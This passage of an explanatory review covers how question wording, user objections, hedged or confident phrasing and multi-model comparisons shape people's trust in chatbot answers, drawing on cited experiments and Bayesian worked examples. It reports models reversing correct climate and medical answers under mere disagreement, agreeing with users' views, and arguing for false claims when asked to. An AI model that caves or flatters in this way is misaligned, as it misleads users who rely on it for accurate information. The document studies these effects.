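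People's beliefs correlated only weakly with how they worded their searches, explaining at most about 6% of the variation. But when a search did favor one side, it had a moderate or large effect on most topics. Readers' opinions followed the query even though ChatGPT's replies mentioned the opposing view, for instance by warning about too much caffeine after listing its benefits.

Participants might have guessed what the researchers wanted and answered accordingly. To check this, Leung and Urminsky told 251 people they were seeing the results of a search for caffeine's benefits, its risks or both, but showed everyone the same balanced results. Opinions did not differ between the three groups, so the search results must have caused the gaps.

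The correlation was stronger, at 0.34, when 713 people chose a food or drink whose health effects they were unsure about. Only 8% said they had worded the search to confirm what they believed, and leaving them out lowered the correlation to 0.31. People may not notice or admit such a motive, but much of this steering seems unintentional.

One-sided searches can also affect what people do. Leung and Urminsky had 346 students search for either the benefits or the risks of caffeine and then choose an energy drink to take home. In the benefits group, 52% chose the caffeinated drink, compared with 36% in the risks group.

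These experiments assigned people one-sided searches that most would not have written themselves. In a study of 751 people, everyone rated caffeine and wrote a search term. Half then searched with their own term, and the rest searched for "caffeine health benefits and risks". Two people who began one point apart ended up, on average, 0.64 points apart if they used their own terms and 0.55 points apart if they used the balanced one.

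The direction of people's own search terms accounted for only 0.045 of the 0.64, or about 7%, so most of the persistence of belief must have other causes. Some participants may have read the results in a biased way, and others may have had good reasons for their opinions that ten search results did not overturn.

### How people question a chatbot

People write to a chatbot in full sentences, which leaves more room for opinion than a few keywords do. *Generative Echo Chamber?* (Sharma, Liao and Xiao, 2024) compared chatbots with conventional web search in a study of 115 people in the United States. Each participant researched a controversial topic, such as whether the government should forgive student debt, and wrote a short essay on it. Some used a search engine, some used a chatbot built on GPT-4, and some used the same chatbot with links to its sources. For each topic, all three systems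 drew on the same 47 documents, with nearly equal numbers for and against.

Sharma and colleagues calculated each person's score as the percentage of queries that favoured their existing view minus the percentage that opposed it. The average was 1.5 points with the search engine, 15.0 with the chatbot and 16.2 with the chatbot that gave sources, so adding sources did not make people's questions more balanced. Participants made about three and a half queries each, so 15 points is roughly one more query favouring their view than opposing it for every two people.

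Search engine users could also favor their own views when choosing which articles to open, so their low score doesn't mean that they were unbiased. On average, they opened 4.5 articles that agreed with them and 3.3 that disagreed. Chatbot users can't choose among articles before the system summarizes them, so they may do some of that selection through their questions instead. Leung and Urminsky found in much larger samples that people's web searches lean toward their beliefs, so the figure of 1.5 points, from only 40 people, may be too low.

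The chatbot users' leaning questions did not significantly change their attitudes or make their essays more one-sided than those of the search engine users. This may be because Sharma and colleagues instructed the chatbot to stay neutral. But when participants later read two new articles, one on each side, chatbot users more strongly favoured the one they agreed with. Their agreement with the two articles differed by about 1.8 points on a five-point scale, compared with 0.8 for the search engine users.

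In a second experiment, with 223 people, Sharma and colleagues gave some participants a chatbot that shared their view and others one that opposed it. People whose chatbot agreed with them scored 43 points for leaning queries, such as "Tell me about the arguments in favor of sanctuary cities," compared with 16 for a neutral chatbot and 12 for an opposing one. People with the agreeing chatbot rated its bias about the same as people with the neutral one rated theirs. By endorsing the user's view, a sycophantic chatbot may therefore also draw out questions that invite further endorsement. The opposing chatbot did not make questions significantly more balanced, although its users wrote more balanced essays.

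### How far models follow the wording

A question that leans toward one answer makes a difference only if the model's answer leans too. *Confirming Our Biases?* (Adas, Tsvilodub et al., 2026) tested this with six models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5 Nano. Every prompt stated a belief and asked a yes-or-no question about it. Half also asked the model to focus on reasons and evidence that either supported or challenged the belief.

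Merely stating a belief had little effect on the models' answers. Adas and colleagues balanced the prompts so that a model that ignored the belief would agree with it 50% of the time, and the six models agreed between 47% and 57% of the time. Gemini leaned slightly toward the user's belief, agreeing in 50% of its answers, disagreeing in 42%, and taking no side in 8%. Similarly, Yun and colleagues found that opposite wordings changed models' answers only slightly.

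Asking for support or a challenge had a much larger effect. The models gave the answer the request pointed to between 59% (Claude) and 84% (Gemini) of the time. This happened even with settled facts. When asked whether the angles of a triangle add up to 180 degrees, models followed the request 75% of the time. Half of the requests pointed to the correct answer, so if the models always followed those, they must also have followed about half of the requests that pointed to the wrong one.

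Models sometimes justified a wrong "no" by pointing out that the angles add up to a different total on a curved surface, so some of these answers were not simple errors. A model that has just been asked for reasons against a belief may also answer "no" as part of the exercise rather than as a sincere assertion. But a user who forgets how they worded the request could easily take the answer as sincere.

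Suppose a model asked to support a claim always says "yes" if the claim is true, and says "yes" half the time if it is false. A "yes" has a likelihood ratio of 2, which would raise someone's confidence in the claim from 70% to 82%. A neutral question would provide far better evidence if the model nearly always answered it correctly.

### What broader answers change

One remedy is to broaden the answer without changing the user's question. Leung and Urminsky had 793 people ask a chatbot how age affects mental abilities. Half received a ChatGPT reply written to be as relevant and accurate as possible, and the rest received one written to cover several perspectives. Both kinds of reply were limited to about 250 words. People who read the broader reply ended up with a more positive view of ageing minds, by about 0.39 standard deviations.

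Broader results had similar effects in search engines. In a study of 770 people on the same topic, a mixture of positive and negative results made opinions about 0.42 standard deviations more positive than people's own searches did. In a study of 193 people on caffeine, alternating the usual results with balanced ones shifted opinions by about 0.31 standard deviations. People did not rate the broader material as significantly less useful or relevant in any of these experiments. But each person saw only one version, so they might have preferred the narrower one in a direct comparison.

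Leung and Urminsky compared average opinions with each other, not with a correct answer, so their results don't show whether the changes in opinion were improvements. A reply that gives both sides equal space could mislead readers if the evidence strongly favours one. They acknowledge that broader results can expose some users to more misinformation, and that someone who wants the Eiffel Tower's opening hours doesn't need several perspectives.

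Getting users to correct for their own wording was less effective. Leung and Urminsky assigned 431 participants to search for either the benefits or the risks of caffeine. Before the search, they asked some participants to consider how the opposite search might have changed their beliefs. This roughly halved the gap between the benefits and risks groups, from 1.67 points to 0.87.

Leung and Urminsky noticed that Microsoft's AI-assisted Bing sometimes broadened a query before searching, turning "nuclear energy is good" into "nuclear energy pros and cons". They still found the narrow search effect on Bing when people asked about caffeine.

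### What happens when the user objects

If a leading question doesn't produce the expected answer, the user can dispute the answer. In November 2026, UNESCO and University College London presented a study of how AI models respond to such objections. According to Global Issues' *AI gets climate science right* (2026), a UN News article, the researchers challenged 15 models' correct answers to climate questions, first with simple disagreement, then with claims of expertise, and then with fabricated evidence. Every model gave way on some answers, and some endorsed the claim that carbon dioxide is not the main driver of climate change.

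About eight in ten of the answers that changed did so at the first sign of disagreement. That is a share of the changed answers, not of all correct answers. InternetUA's *ШІ може поширювати неправдиву інформацію про зміну клімату* (2026), a Ukrainian news report, puts the fall in accuracy at 31 to 35 percentage points across the 15 models. If the models started out about 90% correct, they abandoned a little over a third of their correct answers in all, and roughly three in ten at the first objection.

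These models changed their answers after objections far more easily than the ones in Epstein's test of medical rules, where most models kept theirs. Differences in the models, the subject and the wording of the objections could all have contributed. A user therefore can't take for granted how a model will respond to an objection.

Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025), in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change*, examined why models give in to disagreement. They asked models which of two latitudes was right for a city, then told them what another AI had answered and how often that AI was right. The other AI was fictional, so the researchers could choose whether it agreed. They measured each model's confidence from the probabilities it assigned to the two options, and compared the change in confidence with the change Bayes' rule requires.

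In Gemma 3 12B, the small Google model studied most closely, opposing advice changed confidence 2.58 times as much as it should have, while supporting advice changed it about 1.1 times as much as it should have. Suppose a model is 80% confident and an adviser that is right 70% of the time disagrees. By Bayes' rule, the model's confidence should fall to 63%, so it should keep its answer. If its confidence fell 2.58 times as far, it would be about 37%, and at that level the model should switch.

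Kumaran and colleagues also found an opposite tendency, in which the model kept its first answer more often if it could see that answer. It switched after 85% of opposing advice when the researchers hid its first answer, and after 39% when they left it visible. An ordinary chat resembles the visible condition, because the earlier answer stays on the page. But even in that condition, opposing advice had about twice the effect it should have had, after the researchers allowed for the extra confidence that came from seeing the answer.

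A user's objection differs somewhat from this advice because users rarely state how often they are right, and the models are now old. Still, the results suggest that sycophancy toward the user is not the only explanation for reversals, because here the disagreement came from another AI and the user had expressed no opinion.

### What a reversal is worth

Suppose the man is 70% confident that wine is safe with his medicine, and asks the chatbot why a glass is fine. It replies that he should not drink at all. He writes that he doesn't think that's right, and the chatbot apologizes and says a glass is probably fine. He now has two contradictory answers, and the later one, which agrees with him, looks like a correction.

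If the chatbot is right 80% of the time and his wording did not affect its first reply, that reply should lower his confidence to 37%. How much the reversal should change his confidence depends on how often the chatbot abandons wrong answers compared with right ones. If it abandons both equally often, the reversal has a likelihood ratio of 1 and his confidence should stay at 37%. If it abandons 40% of its wrong answers and 30% of its right ones, the ratio is 4/3 and his confidence should rise only to 44%.

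He would return to 70% if he treated the reversal as a second independent answer, and rise to 90% if he forgot the first answer. Both would be mistakes, because his objection helped produce the reversal.

The UNESCO study challenged only correct answers, so he can't use it to compare how often a chatbot abandons wrong answers and right ones. If a chatbot abandoned 90% of its wrong answers and 30% of its right ones, a reversal would be useful, raising his confidence to 64%. The chatbot's reasons may help him more than the reversal itself. If it explains that its first answer applied to a different medicine with a similar name, he can check that against the packet.

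Instead of objecting, he could ask the same question again, and it probably matters whether he does so in the same chat or a new one. When Kumaran and colleagues gave the model no advice but left its first answer visible, it never switched. When they hid the answer, it switched about 12% of the time, judging by the averages they report. Asking again in the same chat may therefore get the user the same answer, which looks like confirmation, while a new chat gives them a chance at a different one. As the earlier calculation showed, someone who keeps asking until they get an answer they like has learned much less than that answer suggests.

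None of these experiments recorded how often people keep asking until they are satisfied. Leung and Urminsky came closest, in a study of 130 people who searched for information on caffeine. Half of them had to search a second time, with a term they chose. The correlation between original and final beliefs was 0.73 for people who searched twice and 0.58 for those who searched once. The difference could be due to chance, but there is no sign that the second search made people more open to changing their minds.

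Sharma and colleagues required participants to make at least three queries, and they made 3.4 on average, so most must have stopped at three. But these were paid volunteers researching a topic someone else had chosen. A person hoping for a particular answer about their own health has more reason to keep asking.

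## Does a confident answer win over a hedged one?

A chatbot's wording affects what users believe. Suppose a man asks two chatbots whether he can drink wine with his medicine. One says it is safe, and the other says it is probably not safe. He may take the hedge "probably" to mean that the second chatbot knows less. Psychologists call this the confidence heuristic, the assumption that whoever sounds surer knows more and is more often right.

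### Unsure advisers and uncertain advice

Price and Stone (2004), in *Intuitive evaluation of likelihood judgment producers*, had college students compare two fictional financial advisers who estimated how likely various stocks were to rise. One adviser was reasonably well calibrated and the other was overconfident. In all three experiments, students tended to prefer the overconfident adviser. The advisers' confidence also affected how knowledgeable they seemed to students and, in the third experiment, how many correct judgements students thought each adviser had made.

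This preference can reverse when people see mistakes, as Tenney, MacCoun and colleagues found in *Calibration trumps confidence as a basis for witness credibility* (2007). Jarrett describes their two experiments in *Courtroom confidence backfires when a witness makes an error* (2007). In the first, 48 students read a court transcript with a witness who was either certain or unsure. They found the certain witness more credible than the unsure one, but less credible when the transcript showed that the witness had got the time of a theft wrong by an hour and a half.

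In the second experiment, which is closer to the man's problem, 103 participants judged two witnesses, one confident and one unsure, who gave conflicting accounts of a car accident. At first participants found the confident witness more credible. After learning that both witnesses had made a mistake about what they were doing earlier that day, they found the unsure witness more credible. In later experiments with opposing witnesses, MacCoun, Spellman and Tenney found that credibility depended on whether a witness's confidence was justified, not on confidence or accuracy alone.

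Bayes' rule can explain why the same mistake hurts a confident witness's credibility more than an unsure one's. Suppose jurors think a confident witness is equally likely to be an expert, who is right 95% of the time, or a bluffer, who is right 60% of the time. They think an unsure witness is equally likely to be right 80% or 60% of the time. Before any mistake, they should expect the confident witness to be right 77.5% of the time and the unsure one 70%. A mistake is eight times as likely from a bluffer as from an expert, but only twice as likely from the less accurate kind of unsure witness as from the more accurate kind. After one mistake each, they should expect the confident witness to be right 64% of the time and the unsure one 67%.

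Whether people can see an adviser's mistakes may also explain why Price and Stone's results differ from those of Tenney and colleagues. Sah, Moore and MacCoun (2013), in *Cheap talk and credibility*, tested this with 377 people, mostly students, who guessed strangers' weights from five photographs. After each guess, they saw a fictional adviser's estimate and could revise their own. Advisers were either highly confident or not and, independently, either always right or always wrong.

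When participants got no feedback, they moved on average 93% of the way towards a confident adviser's estimate and 60% of the way towards an unsure adviser's. Accuracy made no difference because they could not detect it. When participants learned after each photograph how the adviser had done, they moved 82% of the way towards accurate advisers and 53% towards inaccurate ones, and confidence no longer made a significant difference. They rated unsure but accurate advisers almost as highly as confident, accurate ones. Hedging therefore did little harm to an accurate adviser once people could see the results.

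A third group could get feedback by giving up a ticket in a cash-prize lottery. Thirty-five percent of participants with a confident adviser did so at least once, compared with 53% of those with an unsure one. The adviser's confidence thus made people less likely to seek the information that would have shown whether it was justified.

These experiments do not separate an adviser who seems unsure from advice that is uncertain. A weather forecaster can be quite sure that there is a 70% chance of rain. Gaertig and Simmons (2018) tested the difference in *Do People Inherently Dislike Uncertain Advice?*, which reports 11 studies with 4,806 participants. Participants received advice, forecast an uncertain event, and then rated the advice or chose between two advisers. They thought less of advisers who said they were "not sure", but did not dislike those who gave a range, a numerical probability,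 or a statement that one event was "more likely" than another. When choosing between two advisers, they were more likely to pick the one whose advice was uncertain.

Chicago Booth's *Why Uncertain Advice Might Be Better Than Overconfidence* reports one exception. Participants disliked it when an adviser who seemed confident added "probably". That is the most common kind of hedge in a chatbot's otherwise fluent answer, so the chatbot that tells the man "probably not safe" might have done better to give a number. In later research, Gaertig and Simmons (2023) found that people were generally more likely to choose an adviser's forecast over their own if it came with a confidence interval, a range that probably contains the true value.

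The preference for uncertain advice seems to conflict with Price and Stone's results, since people there preferred an overconfident adviser to a better-calibrated one even though both gave probabilities. Perhaps people like a probability better than a flat prediction but still prefer an extreme probability to a moderate one. The preference may also vary from person to person. *When less confident forecasts signal more expertise* reports that reflective thinkers considered moderately confident advisers more expert than highly confident ones. But in Price and Stone's third experiment, people who enjoy thinking hard seemed to prefer the overconfident adviser more strongly, so it is hard to predict who will favor a confident adviser.

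### How people react to an AI's hedges

In September 2023, Kim, Liao and colleagues tested hedges in answers to difficult yes-or-no medical questions in *I'm Not Sure, But*. They gave 404 people eight questions each and let them use any source they liked. Most participants also saw answers that were presented as coming from a fictional AI search engine but came from Microsoft's Copilot in Bing. Half of these answers were wrong. In one group, half the answers began with a first-person hedge such as "I'm not sure, but it seems", and in another, half began with an impersonal hedge such as "It's not clear, but it seems". The researchers placed the hedges at random, so a hedge did not indicate whether an answer was wrong.

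| Group | Agreed with the AI | Confidence in the AI's answers (1 to 5) | Answered correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI without hedges | 80.9% | 3.95 | 63.9% |
| AI with first-person hedges | 74.8% | 3.66 | 72.8% |
| AI with impersonal hedges | 77.6% | 3.80 | 67.9% |
| No AI | 58.4% | not asked | 74.2% |

Two groups saw hedged AI answers, but only the group that saw first-person hedges differed significantly from the group that saw unhedged answers. People who saw no AI answers did best, because the AI was right only half the time. In these conditions, anything that made people rely less on the AI was likely to help them.

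Kim, Liao and colleagues found that hedges made participants less likely to follow the AI's wrong answers (overreliance) but more likely to reject its right ones (underreliance). Participants in the first-person group followed 56% of the wrong answers without a hedge and 48% of those with one. They rejected 8% of the right answers without a hedge and 11% of those with one. In the impersonal group, hedges reduced overreliance from 67% to 52% but increased underreliance from 5% to 17%.

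A first-person hedge raised people's accuracy by 8.4 points when the answer was wrong and lowered it by 3.0 points when the answer was right. It should therefore improve people's decisions on average if the answer has less than a 74% chance of being right, since $8.4/(8.4+3.0) \approx 0.74$. For impersonal hedges, the threshold is about 57%. These estimates are rough because they come from an exploratory analysis of eight questions. But they suggest that a system that is right 90% of the time would make people's decisions worse on average by hedging at random, so it should save its hedges for the answers most likely to be wrong.

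First-person hedges may also have made people more suspicious of the whole system. When the AI was wrong and did not hedge, people in the first-person group found the right answer 44% of the time, compared with 33% in both the impersonal group and the group that saw no hedges. People in the first-person group were less willing to use the system in future. They were more likely to search the web when an answer had a hedge (34%) than when it did not (23%). Similarly, participants in Sah and colleagues' experiment were more likely to check an unsure adviser.

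Participants interpreted the two kinds of hedge differently. Those who saw impersonal hedges were more likely to think the sources conflicted or the question was hard (52%, compared with 41% of those who saw first-person hedges) and less likely to blame the AI's limits (7%, compared with 21%). A system that gives contradictory answers by chance could therefore mislead users by saying "It's not clear", because the evidence may be clear. A few participants thought the system hedged to avoid blame or to seem more human.

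Personal wording may also weaken confident claims. *"I am certain" is less credible than "It is certain" (2024)* reports this effect in its title. The effect would ease the concern of Kim, Liao and colleagues that first-person wording could make unjustified confidence more persuasive.

Features other than hedges also affect how sure an answer sounds. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) had 301 people read models' answers with explanations and estimate how likely each answer was to be right. They compared these estimates with the models' confidence, calculated from the probabilities the models assigned to possible answers. Given a random pair of one right and one wrong answer, the models' confidence was higher for the right one about 75% to 78% of the time, while readers' confidence was higher for it only about 59% to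 60% of the time. Guessing would give 50%. The models' standard explanations thus left out much of the information in the models' probabilities about which answers were doubtful.

Steyvers and colleagues then varied the length of the explanations and their wording, from "I am not sure" to "I am sure". Readers' confidence followed the wording closely. It also rose with length, although longer explanations did not help readers tell right answers from wrong ones. A typical long explanation had 64 to 115 words, depending on the model, while the shortest replies had about nine words and gave no reasons. A user who compares a long answer with a short one may therefore trust the long one more, even if neither contains a hedge.

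To estimate what honest wording would do, the researchers kept only the judgements in which the wording happened to match the model's confidence. In these, readers' estimates were better calibrated and better at distinguishing right answers from wrong ones. But in the multiple-choice experiments, where participants also answered the questions themselves, matching the wording did not make their answers more accurate. Knowing that an answer is doubtful does not help much if you don't know which of the other three options is right.

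Both studies are early. Kim, Liao and colleagues used answers from July 2023, and Steyvers and colleagues used GPT-3.5, Google's PaLM 2 and a version of GPT-4o, all long outdated. People have since had more time to get used to chatbots. In the 2025 experiment on facts and opinions described earlier, Wu and colleagues compared hedged responses with plain ones and with emphatic ones that used words such as "undoubtedly". On a scale from 0 to 100, beliefs moved towards the AI's position by an average of 10.6 points after hedged responses, 15.6 after plain ones and 13.2 after emphatic ones.

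Plain responses also made people more likely to switch sides than hedged ones did, but emphatic responses did not make a significant difference. Participants moved away from the AI's position after 23% of hedged responses, compared with about 18% of the others. An answer therefore doesn't need emphatic wording to have an advantage over a hedged one. Wu and colleagues noticed that their model left out hedges by default, so readers can infer little about an answer's reliability from its plain tone.

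### Do hedges deserve to be heeded?

Relying less on a hedged answer makes sense only if models hedge when they have reason to. One way to check is to ask a model the same question repeatedly. Researchers treat the share of answers that don't contradict the first one as the model's internal confidence. A hedge is faithful if it matches this confidence, so a faithful hedge warns users that asking again might produce a different answer.

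Liu and Cohan (2026), in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, tested 13 models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on 11 sets of questions. They did not assume that models use words as people do. A model might say "perhaps" when it is 90% confident, and users could learn what it means if the model is consistent. For each phrase, they calculated the model's average internal confidence when using it, then checked how much that average changed on other questions.

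It held up fairly well on new questions of the same kind, with an average error of 8 to 16 percentage points. On other kinds of question, the error was 12 to 29 points. GPT-5's error rose from 11 to 26 points. A user who had learned how to interpret "likely" in GPT-5's answers to trivia questions could therefore badly misinterpret it in answers to medical ones.

The phrases were also hard to tell apart because their average confidence levels were close together. In Gemini 3.1 Pro, the typical spread between phrases was 8% of their mean, so if they averaged 80% confidence, most would fall within about six points of that. Larger models did seem to have several distinct levels of confidence, but within a narrow range.

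Most models' phrases ranked in a similar order on different sets of questions, partly because Liu and Cohan counted the absence of a hedge as a phrase. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, the correlation between rankings was 0.86, where 1 would mean identical rankings, but it fell to 0.39 when they left out unhedged sentences. Users of such a model can learn something from whether it hedges, but much less from which hedge it uses.

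People can misread even consistent hedges. In *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?*, Duan, Liu and colleagues (2026) collected ratings from earlier studies of how people interpret 115 phrases. They then gave each phrase a score for GPT-4o, choosing the scores that best predicted whether the model's answers to a set of science questions were correct.

| Phrase | How people read it | Fitted score for GPT-4o |
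|---|---|---|
| Almost certain | 0.92 | 0.68 |
| Very likely | 0.85 | 0.36 |
| Likely | 0.66 | 0.00 |
| I think | 0.63 | 0.71 |

People read "very likely" as a probability of about 85%, well above "I think". But GPT-4o's "very likely" answers were less reliable than its "I think" answers, so a reader who preferred the more confident phrase would have favoured the less reliable answers. The scores in the full table run from exactly 0 to exactly 1, which suggests that Duan and colleagues may have rescaled them, so the 36% figure for "very likely" isn't necessarily the share of those answers that were right. GPT-4o is also an old model, and some phrases may have been rare in its answers.

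Training can make hedges more faithful to a model's internal confidence. *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs* (Liu, Caciularu and colleagues, 2026) describes a two-stage method. In the first stage, the model writes several answers to a question and gives a confidence score for each sentence. Training then rewards answers whose scores match the model's internal confidence, along with other qualities such as accuracy.

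The model also predicts what share of its scores will match, and training gives more weight to good answers for which this prediction is accurate. If $F$ is the actual share and $\hat F$ the predicted one, the measure of accuracy is

$$Z = 1 - (\hat F - F)^2$$

Suppose seven of an answer's ten scores match, so $F = 0.7$. If the model predicted 0.9, then $Z = 0.96$, and if it predicted 0.1, then $Z = 0.64$. When an answer's scores are more faithful than average, training multiplies the credit for faithfulness by $1 + Z$, which is 1.96 in the first case and 1.64 in the second.

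In the second stage, another model rewrites the answer and adds hedges that fit the scores. Liu, Caciularu and colleagues trained on only one dataset, but they report that the hedges were more faithful than those from earlier methods across ten tasks, without lowering accuracy. Human judges preferred the wording to that of the strongest rival method in an average of 96% of comparisons. They rated qualities such as naturalness and helpfulness, so their preference doesn't show whether the hedges helped anyone make better decisions.

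Even perfectly faithful hedging would not warn users about every error. As described earlier, GPT-5 mini gave the same wrong answer ten times out of ten for 13.9% of business hypotheses. Its internal confidence in those answers was high, so a faithful system would have stated them without a hedge. To be calibrated as well, the system would need evidence beyond its own consistency that it tends to get such questions wrong.

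### "Probably B" against "A"

We can now return to the man with the wine. He is 70% confident in A, that it is safe. One chatbot is overconfident and tells him "A". The other is calibrated and tells him "probably B". Suppose the overconfident chatbot's flat statements are right 60% of the time, and the calibrated one is right 80% of the time when it says "probably". If he knew this, he would multiply his odds by $0.6/0.4$ for the first answer and by $0.2/0.8$ for the second:

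$$\frac{0.7}{0.3} \times \frac{0.6}{0.4} \times \frac{0.2}{0.8} = 0.875$$

His confidence in A should therefore fall to 47%. But suppose he knows nothing about their records and judges them by how sure they sound. If he assumes that a flat statement is right 95% of the time and a "probably" 70%, his confidence in A would rise to 95%. The table shows the results for people with other prior beliefs.

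| Confidence in A beforehand | Afterwards, judging by wording | Afterwards, knowing the records |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 78% | 14% |
| 50% | 89% | 27% |
| 70% | 95% | 47% |

The man's belief and the wording both favour A, so his choosing A would not show which had persuaded him. The choice of the person who starts at 30% is more revealing, because that person's belief favours B and only the wording favours A. The difference could also change whether the man drinks the wine. If he drinks it only when he is at least 90% sure it is safe, as in the earlier example, he would skip it at 70% but drink it at 95%.

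His reasoning is not foolish, because it can be sensible to assume that confidence reflects knowledge when you know nothing else about an adviser. But he may not notice that he is favouring the answer he wanted, because the confident wording gives him a respectable reason to choose it.

None of the AI experiments described here set a hedged answer against a confident one that contradicted it, so they don't show how often people would behave like this. We also can't work it out from reactions to single answers. In Kim, Liao and colleagues' experiment, someone who rejected a hedged "yes" had to choose "no" without an AI explanation supporting it. With two chatbots, each answer comes with its own explanation, and the disagreement is a reason to doubt both. People may also notice a difference in tone more when they see both answers together, but it is unclear which answer that would help. Tenney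 and colleagues' participants at first believed the confident witness, while Gaertig and Simmons's participants tended to choose the adviser whose advice was uncertain.

An experiment could separate the influence of confident wording from that of prior belief by asking people which answer they favour, then randomly hedging either that answer or its opposite. Wording matters more if people choose the confident answer whichever one they favoured, and belief matters more if they stay with the answer they favoured whether or not it was hedged.

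Feedback on past accuracy should weaken the effect of wording, as it did in Sah and colleagues' experiment, but the man would still have his prior belief. Suppose he judges the two chatbots as the jurors judged the witnesses, and sees each make one mistake. Before the mistakes, the two answers would raise his confidence in A from 70% to 77.5%. After them, his confidence should be about 67%. He now trusts the calibrated chatbot slightly more than the overconfident one, but he still leans towards A because he did from the start.

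A longer record would help more, as long as it grouped answers by their wording. A chatbot that is right 90% of the time overall might be right only 80% of the time when it says "probably", and the man needs the second figure. He is unlikely to collect that figure himself, because he would have to note how each answer was worded and later find out whether the answer was right. The developer could measure it on test questions and show it beside the answer, though a figure from trivia questions might not hold for questions about medicine.

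## Does it help to show users that the answers disagree?

Someone who asks one chatbot a question once can't tell whether a second answer would differ, and few people look for one. In *When Should I Trust This?*, Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,000 American AI users and found that comparing several chatbots was one of the least common ways of checking an answer.

Some companies now compare AI answers for their users. Constellation Research's *Microsoft 365 Copilot’s Researcher agent goes multi-model* (2026) describes Council, a feature that Microsoft added in March to an AI agent that writes research reports. Microsoft says Council gives GPT and Claude the same question, shows both full reports, and summarizes where they agree and diverge. It says users can then choose or combine the results "with higher confidence". *Perplexity Launches Model Council to Cross Validate AI Answers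 Across Top Models* describes a similar feature from Perplexity, an AI search company, in which three models answer the question and another merges their answers into one that shows where they differ.

Whether higher confidence is justified depends on how often the models are right when they agree. There are other ways to show a conflict, and each requires the user to do a different task.

| Display | What the user sees | What the user has to do |
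|---|---|---|
| Answers side by side | Several full answers to one question | Read them all, find the conflict and decide who is right |
| Marked passages | One answer with the doubtful parts coloured | Work out why a part is doubtful and check it |
| Confidence or factuality label | One answer with "low confidence", "30%" or source icons | Know what the label measures and how much weight to give it |
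| Component assessments | An overall answer and the separate judgements behind it | Decide what their agreement or conflict means for the overall answer |
| Opposing argument | An answer and a case against it | Weigh arguments that may be hard to verify |

### When agreement looks like proof

In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) tested component assessments on 240 people in Germany and Austria with experience buying or evaluating used cars. Each participant looked at the photographs and specifications of 16 cars and judged whether each asking price was reasonable or too high. Three car experts had already decided the correct answers.

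Participants also saw advice from GPT-5.1. The researchers had asked the model about each car three times, giving it only the photographs, only the specifications, and then both. Everyone saw the advice based on both, and half the participants also saw the two separate assessments. Some participants in each half also got written explanations.

Mishra and colleagues chose the cars so that the overall advice was right 75% of the time, whether or not the two separate assessments agreed. Agreement therefore gave no information about whether the advice was correct, but it still affected what participants did.

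| Separate assessments | Followed right advice | Rejected wrong advice |
|---|---|---|
| Agreed, hidden from participants | 70.8% | 37.5% |
| Agreed, shown to participants | 80.0% | 25.0% |
| Disagreed, hidden from participants | 68.8% | 46.2% |
| Disagreed, shown to participants | 69.4% | 46.7% |

When participants could see that the assessments agreed, they followed the advice more often, whether it was right or wrong, but seeing a disagreement made almost no difference.

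Showing agreement raised accuracy on those cars from about 62% to 66%, but only because the advice was right three times as often as it was wrong. Accuracy rose by 9.2 points where the advice was right and fell by 12.5 points where it was wrong. If people had responded the same way to advice that was right less than about 58% of the time, showing agreement would have lowered accuracy overall, since $12.5/(12.5+9.2) \approx 0.58$. Across all the cars, showing the assessments raised accuracy by 2.2 points, which was not statistically significant.

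Explanations had a somewhat better effect. They made participants follow right advice more often (74.6%, up from 69.9%) without significantly reducing how often they rejected wrong advice. But even participants who saw both assessments and explanations were right only 66.9% of the time, whereas always following the advice would have made them right 75% of the time. About two thirds of all rejections in the experiment were mistakes.

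It made some sense for participants to trust the advice more when the assessments agreed, since agreement is usually some evidence and they got no feedback that could teach them it was none here. However, both assessments came from the same model, so they could easily share an error. Participants also didn't trust the advice less when the assessments disagreed. By Bayes' rule, if agreement is a reason to trust the advice more, disagreement must be a reason to trust it less. Perhaps the extra detail made the AI seem more trustworthy in general, which could have hidden a small loss of trust when the assessments conflicted.

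Some people say they treat agreement as proof. Swoopes and colleagues showed participants ten GPT-4 answers to the question of whether Jupiter is denser than Saturn. One participant said that if the main answer was always the same, "I wouldn't even check Google". Another thought the repetition meant the model might be drawing on a reliable source. Jupiter is denser, but models can also be consistently wrong.

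### When users miss or misread the conflict

Mishra and colleagues did not record whether participants looked at the separate assessments, so some may have missed the conflicts. Others may have noticed them without knowing what they meant. The written explanations gave little help because one covered only the car's visible condition, the other covered only its specifications, and neither addressed why the two assessments differed.

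Participants may also have treated the overall advice and the two assessments as three votes. There were only two possible answers, so when the assessments conflicted, the advice always matched one of them. A conflict would then have looked like a two-to-one majority for the advice, and many people in the experiments described earlier went with the majority.

Showing users several full answers side by side gives them more information, but also much more to read. Swoopes and colleagues showed each of their 19 participants one answer and two sets of ten answers. In one of the sets, similar sentences had matching colours. Participants rated how much they trusted the system, how human it seemed and how hard the task was. Seeing ten answers instead of one made no significant difference to any of these ratings, and neither did the colours. With so few participants, the study could have detected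 only a large effect.

The participants' comments suggest that people can interpret disagreement between answers in opposite ways. Some trusted the model less when its answers to a logic puzzle varied. But a participant who had asked who invented the lightbulb thought the variety showed that the model was "very capable of giving out good information", whether or not all the facts were true. Another said that varied answers made the model seem more human. The invention of the lightbulb has a complicated history, so different answers could each add something true. But when a question has only one right answer, disagreement means that at least one of the answers is wrong, and a user who takes it as a sign of knowledge is mistaken.

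A short label gives users less to read, but they still have to know what it measures. Warren and colleagues interviewed eight people who used AI regularly and found that they understood "confidence" in several ways. Some took a percentage to mean the chance that the answer was right, while others took it to mean the share of the answer that was accurate or that came from the cited source. One thought high confidence meant the chatbot had already checked its answer, so she would not need to. Several switched between meanings during the interview.

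Warren and colleagues then ran an experiment with 5,151 American adults who used AI at least once a month. Each person saw a screenshot of a chatbot answering a question about snake plant care, a physics problem or the dose of a blood pressure medicine. Some answers were wrong. The wrong medical answer gave a starting dose five times too high.

Some screenshots had no indicator. The rest had a confidence label, the same label in a more prominent bubble, a percentage, source icons, or source icons with a sentence about confidence. In the medical example, the low-confidence sentence warned that not all the sources agreed, so it came close to being a notice of disagreement.

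People rated the accuracy of answers at 3.77 on a five-point scale when the indicator showed high confidence and 3.62 when it showed low confidence, a difference of only 0.15 points. There was no sign that the sentences worked better than the labels or percentages. People were also poor at spotting errors themselves, rating right answers at 3.78 and wrong ones at 3.63.

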